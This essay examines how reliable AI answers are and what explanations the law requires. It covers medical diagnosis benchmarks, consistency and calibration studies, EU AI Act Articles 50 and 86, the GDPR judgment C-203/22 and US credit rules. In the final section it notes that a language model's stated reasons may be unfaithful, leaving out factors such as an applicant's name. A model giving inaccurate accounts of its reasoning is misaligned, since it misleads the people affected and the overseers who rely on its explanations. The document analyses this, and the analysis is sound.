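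*"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, reports that Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from US emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

With 304 cases, the 83% figure has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. A hospital could take the result as evidence of accuracy without knowing how the system reaches a diagnosis.

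The doctors in the comparison, however, were generalists, and 박 cites TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the test was a simulation and did not establish whether patients would be better off. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, are working on a study with real patients.

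When doctors publish a case because it was hard to diagnose, the diagnosis is usually an unusual disease. A high score on such cases therefore doesn't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone who has a common one.

Suppose 10 of a clinic's 10,000 patients have a certain rare disease, and the system recognises it in 83% of them but wrongly diagnoses it in 1% of the other patients. It would correctly diagnose about 8 patients and wrongly diagnose about 100, so only about 7% of its diagnoses of this disease would be correct. The test on published cases measures the first rate but not the second, although the emergency cases give some evidence about more ordinary patients.

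Tests on real patients' records come closer to practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. The study's cases included patients whom an emergency department had already treated. For one of them, the model correctly suggested that lupus, an autoimmune disease, was causing the symptoms.

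Results like these can go out of date quickly. Shanmugam, Agrawal and colleagues concluded in *Generative AI in Medicine* (2024) that the models of the time were not reliable enough to diagnose patients without a clinician's supervision. The new results give good reason to reconsider that judgment, but a hospital that relies on them would need to retest its system after each major update.

### Right once and right every time

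A model with a high average score can still behave unreliably. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped 544 questions into 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

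To see why the two scores differ, suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family. Its score on a single try is 23/24, or 96%. The stricter score is based on every way of picking four of the six answers to each question. For the question with the mistake, only 5 of the 15 ways avoid the wrong answer, so the model's stricter score for that family is 33%.

If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right on each try, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The best models did better than this because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions.

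On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right. Asking again may help a user notice that a model is inconsistent, but it is little help if the model is wrong every time.

People also can't easily guess which questions a model will get wrong. In the study, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. A correct answer to one question was weak evidence that a model would answer its variants correctly. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the models made few mistakes on the other three.

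The benchmark probably overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. But the study shows why a hospital should test a model repeatedly and with varied wording.

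### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model that is sometimes wrong would be easier to trust if it could flag the answers that are likely to be wrong. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct.

Researchers often measure calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

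calibration error = √[ Σ (n / N) × (accuracy − confidence)² ]

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 72 right, then gives 100 with 60% confidence and gets 54 right. The gaps are 18 and 6 percentage points, so the calibration error is √(½ × 18² + ½ × 6²), or about 13 points.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article about a test with 2,500 expert-level questions, reproduces results that the company Scale AI reported in February 2026.

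| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points |

These errors are very large. A model that gave 96% confidence for every answer and got 46% right would have an error of 50 points. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may be better calibrated. The questions are also much harder than those most people ask, and some of the official answers may be wrong, which would make a model that is confident and right look overconfident. An independent investigation suggested that around 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong.

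Good calibration would still not be enough. If a model is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the wrong answers. A model can also be calibrated on average but overconfident about one subject. A patient asking about a drug would need to know how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy on drug questions.

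Doubt expressed in words has the same problem. Kelly and colleagues found that when Anthropic's models got a question wrong, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Anthropic's models may give users more warning of mistakes, or they may hedge more whether they are right or wrong. The researchers did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so the results can't settle which.

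### What EU law requires

Someone refused a job or a loan wants to know why, and none of this evidence explains it. Even if a model is right about 99% of applicants, she could be in the other 1%. The consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without insight into how a decision was made, people cannot tell whether it was justified, detect errors or discrimination, or challenge an unfair outcome.

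The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* adds that Article 50 covers AI-generated content, deepfakes and systems that recognise emotions.

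Companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. Those with systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These rules let users know that they are dealing with AI or its output, but don't require anyone to explain an answer.

Article 86 does give some people a right to an explanation. When an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person can ask the organisation to explain it if they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. According to the Act's introductory text, reproduced by Springlex, the explanation should give people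 a basis for exercising their rights, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union amended the Act and postponed several sections on high-risk systems, including the rules that classify them. Article 86 covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for recruitment and credit scoring, and the postponed rules apply to these systems from 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but the article depends on a classification that does not yet apply.

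Even after that date, the amended Act will cover high-risk systems that were on the market before then only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists their deadline as August 2030.

The right also has gaps in medicine. Most diagnostic systems count as high-risk under Annex I, as medical devices, rather than under Annex III, so Article 86 does not cover them. The right does not help a patient who asks a chatbot about two drugs either, because no organisation has used the answer to make a decision about her.

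### The judgment on a €10 phone contract

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what that right means (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the court enforcing that decision asked the EU court what the company had to do.

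According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release about the judgment, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of his personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have led to a different result.

Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* adds that the information must relate to the individual case, and that a detailed description of every step is not enough either.

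A company cannot refuse to explain just because the information is a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This matters for generative models because most leading developers keep their models' parameters private.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before chatbots existed, and it still does. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the lender's required score is not enough.

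The official commentary on Regulation B says the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can simply write "length of residence", for example. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

| Rule | Who must explain | What they must explain |
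|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that made the decision | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | The company responsible for the automated processing | Which personal data it used, and how |
| US credit law | The lender | The main factors it actually considered |

None of these rules requires an account of a model's neurons or circuits. A complete record of the calculation would fail the European court's test because the customer could not understand it. A convincing explanation that does not describe what was actually applied or considered would also fail, under both the court's test and the US commentary.

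### Could a chatbot's own reasons meet these rules?

Suppose a bank has a language model assess loan applications and sends each applicant the model's stated reasons. The reasons would be clear, specific and about the applicant's own case. But they may not be faithful, because models often leave out what changed their answer, which here might be the applicant's name.

The bank could test the reasons by changing the application and running the model again. This would also produce the kind of information the European court suggested. If an application contains 20 facts, the bank could change each one in turn and run every version, including the original, 30 times. Those 630 runs would cost $6.30 at one cent each. The applicant might learn that the model would usually have approved the loan if her income had been €200 a month higher.

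This test can miss reasons that overlap, such as a low income and a short employment history, just as removing one word at a time from a prompt can. Testing every pair of facts as well would take another 5,700 runs and cost $57, which might be reasonable for a mortgage but not for a €10 phone contract.

Chance can also affect the decision. If the model refuses the same application in 18 of 30 runs, the facts in the application don't fully explain why it refused this time. The bank would have to disclose this to explain the refusal honestly, and it would have trouble defending a procedure that might have approved the same applicant on another run.

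The bank could avoid most of these problems by using the model only to extract the applicant's income and debts from her payslips and bank statements, and then applying a simple rule to make the decision. It could truthfully tell her that it refused the loan because her debt payments exceeded 40% of her income, and she could check both figures against her own documents.

That works less well when an organisation wants the model's judgment. An employer who asks a chatbot which of two cover letters is better cannot replace the comparison with a simple rule. Swapping the names would show whether they affected the answer, but not why the model rated one letter higher. If he reads the letters and decides for himself, he can give his own reasons, but then the chatbot saves him little work.
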